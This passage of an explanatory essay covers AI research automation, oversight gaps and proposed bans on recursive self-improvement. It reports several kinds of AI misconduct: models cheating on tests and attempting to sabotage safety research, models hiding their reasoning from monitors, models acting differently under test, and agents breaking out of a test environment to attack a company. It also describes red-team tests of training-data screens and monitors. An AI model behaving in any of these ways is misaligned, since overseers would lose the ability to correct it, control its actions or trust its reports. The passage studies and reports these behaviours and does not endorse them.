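Read literally, the broad version of the moratorium would also cover the closed loops that already run chemical plants and self-driving cars. One commenter suggests that regulators start with the limits control engineers set for each adjustment. Such limits work for a valve because engineers know roughly what each setting does. Nobody can state a safe range for changes to a model's weights, but a developer can restrict which files an agent may edit and keep the evaluator out of its reach.

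Another commenter calls the proposal a "non-starter" because it achieves safety by crippling what AI can do. Worley replies that most AI safety policies work this way, and that a government might accept the loss deliberately. The size of the loss depends on how many changes need approval. The AIDE² loop kept only seven rewrites in eight days, so a person could have approved each one with little delay. A company whose agents produce thousands of changes a day would lose far more, and it would also fall behind any competitor that ignored the rule.

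### When there is too much to review

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, give a more precise account of what people stand to lose. They say that someone has oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand it and use that understanding to control it. Their main concern is the *oversight gap*:

$$\text{oversight gap} = \text{oversight needed} - \text{oversight achieved}$$

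Automation can increase the need for oversight while reducing people's ability to provide it. Agents produce more experiments and code to review, and if progress is faster, each decision matters more because the next model may be a bigger jump. Researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. If companies also employ fewer researchers, a handful of people could make the most dangerous decisions with few others to check them.

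Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave extensive records, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. AI tools can do some of the checking, and researchers who spend less time on routine code could spend more on review, though that depends on their employers. If engineers merge eight times as much code, as at Anthropic, but spend the same total time on review, they spend an eighth as long on each line.

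One of the most useful records is a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing this reasoning in training, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which OpenAI often does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any. Pachocki thinks better monitoring methods are possible, such as combining the written reasoning with signals from inside the network, but expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

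### How a flaw could pass to the next model

Weak oversight matters more when a model helps to make its successor, because a flaw that people miss may not stay in one model. It could spread in five steps:

1. A model learns a bad habit in training, such as cheating on tests.
2. The habit affects what the model makes for its successor, such as training data, grades or code.
3. The checks on that material miss the problem.
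4. The successor learns the habit but passes its own tests, perhaps because the habit rarely shows.
5. The successor takes over the job of making and checking material for the next model.

Experiments have demonstrated parts of this chain. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans describes a model whose training at Anthropic taught it to cheat on coding tasks. The cheating developed into broader *misalignment*, or behaviour that conflicts with what developers want. When the researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, the model attempted sabotage.

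A model can also pass on a trait without any sabotage. In experiments on "subliminal learning" reported by The Decoder, a model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the word never appeared in them. The transfer worked only when both models had the same architecture. A successor made by further training an existing model might therefore inherit traits this way, while one with a new architecture might not.

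One defence is to screen the training data. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of this defence at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They instructed Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a safety screen similar to those the company uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The test favoured the attacker because Claude could practise against the screen. Nobody deployed the resulting models. The test shows that harmful data can pass such a screen, but not that a model would write it without instructions. Anthropic also has other defences and can use the examples to improve the screen.

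Ordinary mistakes could persist in the same way. A commenter on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* imagines a chatbot that researches facts and then removes any text that contradicts its findings from its successor's training data. If the chatbot accepts a false claim, it will remove the corrections, and its successor will be trained without them.

Whether a flaw grows or fades depends on how much of it each generation passes on. If it appears in a share $f_0$ of tasks and each generation multiplies that share by $m$, then after $n$ generations the share is

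$$f_n = f_0 m^n$$

If each generation of models multiplies a flaw's frequency by $m$, a flaw that starts in one task in 10,000 would reach about one in ten after ten generations if $m = 2$, and about one in ten million if $m = 0.5$. Nobody has measured $m$ for a real series of models. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss the flaw about 90% of the time at its starting frequency and only 20% of the time after four doublings, so a growing flaw should eventually become visible. But that assumes models behave the same way in tests as in real work, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

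Anthropic considers two outcomes possible. Today's rare misalignment could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Models could instead be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they find none.

There is some evidence for the hopeful outcome. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked alone on ten kinds of failure, one at a time, including deception and violations of privacy. It searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models. For all ten, it found fixes that improved benchmark scores without reducing the capabilities the researchers measured. Anthropic acknowledges that the benchmarks are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that it did not test whether the fixes survive extensive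 reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters because Pachocki describes how a model that starts out well aligned can learn to bend its principles when further training pushes it towards very hard goals.

### Slowing down by agreement

Pachocki expects that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, and believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He recommends directing automated research towards safety and coordinating to slow down where necessary. Under his proposal, companies' voluntary safety policies would become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, and says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it has to.

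OpenAI has already paused some training, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. But it also directs its research towards self-improvement, which Pachocki considers the only way to stay at the frontier. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI admits in a companion article that it does not yet know how to reach full, aligned self-improvement safely.

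Pachocki's strongest reason for quickly training smarter models is defence against other AI, for example by securing computer systems before attackers can break into them. Kahn finds this argument circular, though it isn't strictly so, because a company may need better defences if its rivals keep training smarter models. But the argument gets weaker if everyone slows down, so it is a poor reason to reject a joint slowdown.

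Mowshowitz, in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, praises the essay but wants binding commitments, and suggests making them enforceable under California's AI safety law, SB 53. Mowshowitz also calls reliance on automated alignment researchers "the worst possible alignment plan". The chain of inheritance is one reason for concern, since a flawed model could run the research meant to find its flaw. But Claude's ten fixes suggest that such research can help when people can measure the failure independently.

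Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. It says several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and an agreement would need to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Verification is the hardest part. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, its chips and electricity have many other uses, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic notes that countries have verified arms agreements before, such as the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but that the trust and inspection systems took decades to build.

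Self-improvement makes verification even harder. An agreement that counted only large training runs would miss better harnesses and many improvements in training methods. Inspectors could watch data centres instead, since most research needs chips for experiments, but they would have to tell forbidden experiments apart from a company's ordinary work for its customers.

These conditions are also easy to accept because nobody can meet them yet. Anthropic says it could pause alone immediately, but that this would mainly change which company leads. That is a reasonable objection to relying on one company's pause, but it also means every company can favour a slowdown in principle and keep going until somebody builds the verification system. Anthropic has promised to do research towards that system.

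### A ban on recursive self-improvement

Some American lawmakers want to ban recursive self-improvement (RSI) without waiting for companies to agree. In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill that included a temporary ban on recursive AI, as Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reports. On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Representative Greg Casar posted "Ban RSI". Casar later called a separate, short bill against RSI an important priority for the next Congress and hoped for Republican support, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

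When asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to a broader bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, introduced with Senator Bernie Sanders in September. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also counts systems that someone could easily modify to meet the first standard. In a press release from Sanders's office, Casar says the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models.

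The bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. It prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, even for internal use. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that today's models already have this trait, since the sponsors say that current AI "can automate research to build smarter AI". It adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

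The wording is as broad as the objection says, although the sponsors may have intended that, since they also want a pause. The objection is more serious for a short bill meant to ban only self-improvement. People would likely dispute the meaning of "greatly", much as METR and Anthropic disputed whether progress had doubled, but with criminal penalties at stake.

A narrower law could ban an activity instead of a capability. For example, it could prohibit AI systems from training a successor unless a person approves each important change. Keeta's customer-service loop, in which a person approves every release, might then remain legal. But a company could comply by having somebody approve changes without understanding them. A ban on capabilities avoids this loophole, but it would also cover models that millions of people use for other work. Neither kind of American law would bind developers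 abroad, so the verification problem would remain.

### Measuring how closed the loop is

Auditors, regulators and rival companies would all need to know how much of the research still depends on people. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures, drawn from experiments, staff surveys, daily operations and company records. These six bear most directly on human control:

| Measure | What it would show | What companies must do first |
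|---|---|---|
| AI permission lists | Which actions AI systems may take with little or no human approval | Choose which actions to track and keep the list current |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shapes research priorities, training runs and releases | Agree which decisions count and survey staff about them |
| Researchers' time | How many hours people spend on oversight | Install time-tracking software and protect privacy |
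| Defects in AI-made work | How many errors remain at each level of review | Label each piece of work by how closely people checked it |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI systems sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Define an incident and build ways to detect it |
| Use of computing power | How much goes to running AI systems inside the company | Classify what the chips are doing |

A list of what an AI system may do without human approval comes closest to showing whether the loop is closed. If the system may start a training run, judge the result and adopt the new model without approval, no person has to be involved. But the list doesn't show what people do in practice. An employee who approves 500 changes an hour satisfies a rule requiring human approval without providing much oversight. Combining the list with data on how researchers spend their time would help to reveal such cases.

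The defect rate measures the oversight gap most directly, but it is easy to misread. If people review the riskiest changes most closely, those changes may contain more defects than changes nobody read, even though the review helped. A company could correct for this by choosing some changes at random for close review.

Financial measures are easier to collect but less informative about control. One is the *capital share*, the part of research spending that goes on computing power. A company that spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on everything else has a capital share of 60%. The share should rise as AI replaces human labour, but a 30% increase in chip prices would also raise it, to 66%, without any new automation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. For example, if AI's role in important decisions and the defects in its work both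 increased, that would be a stronger warning than either change alone.

They also propose testing a company's defences directly. Researchers would instruct an AI system to subvert experiments in a sealed copy of the company's systems, then count how often the monitors catch it. This would measure how well the monitors work against an AI system that is trying to evade them, but not how often a system would try without being instructed to.

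Companies may not want to publish all of these figures, because some are commercially sensitive or could embarrass them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive ones confidentially and, where possible, publish totals for the whole industry. Outside researchers could estimate others, such as staff numbers and the use of computing power, from public sources. Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide the fact that only one company had closed its loop.
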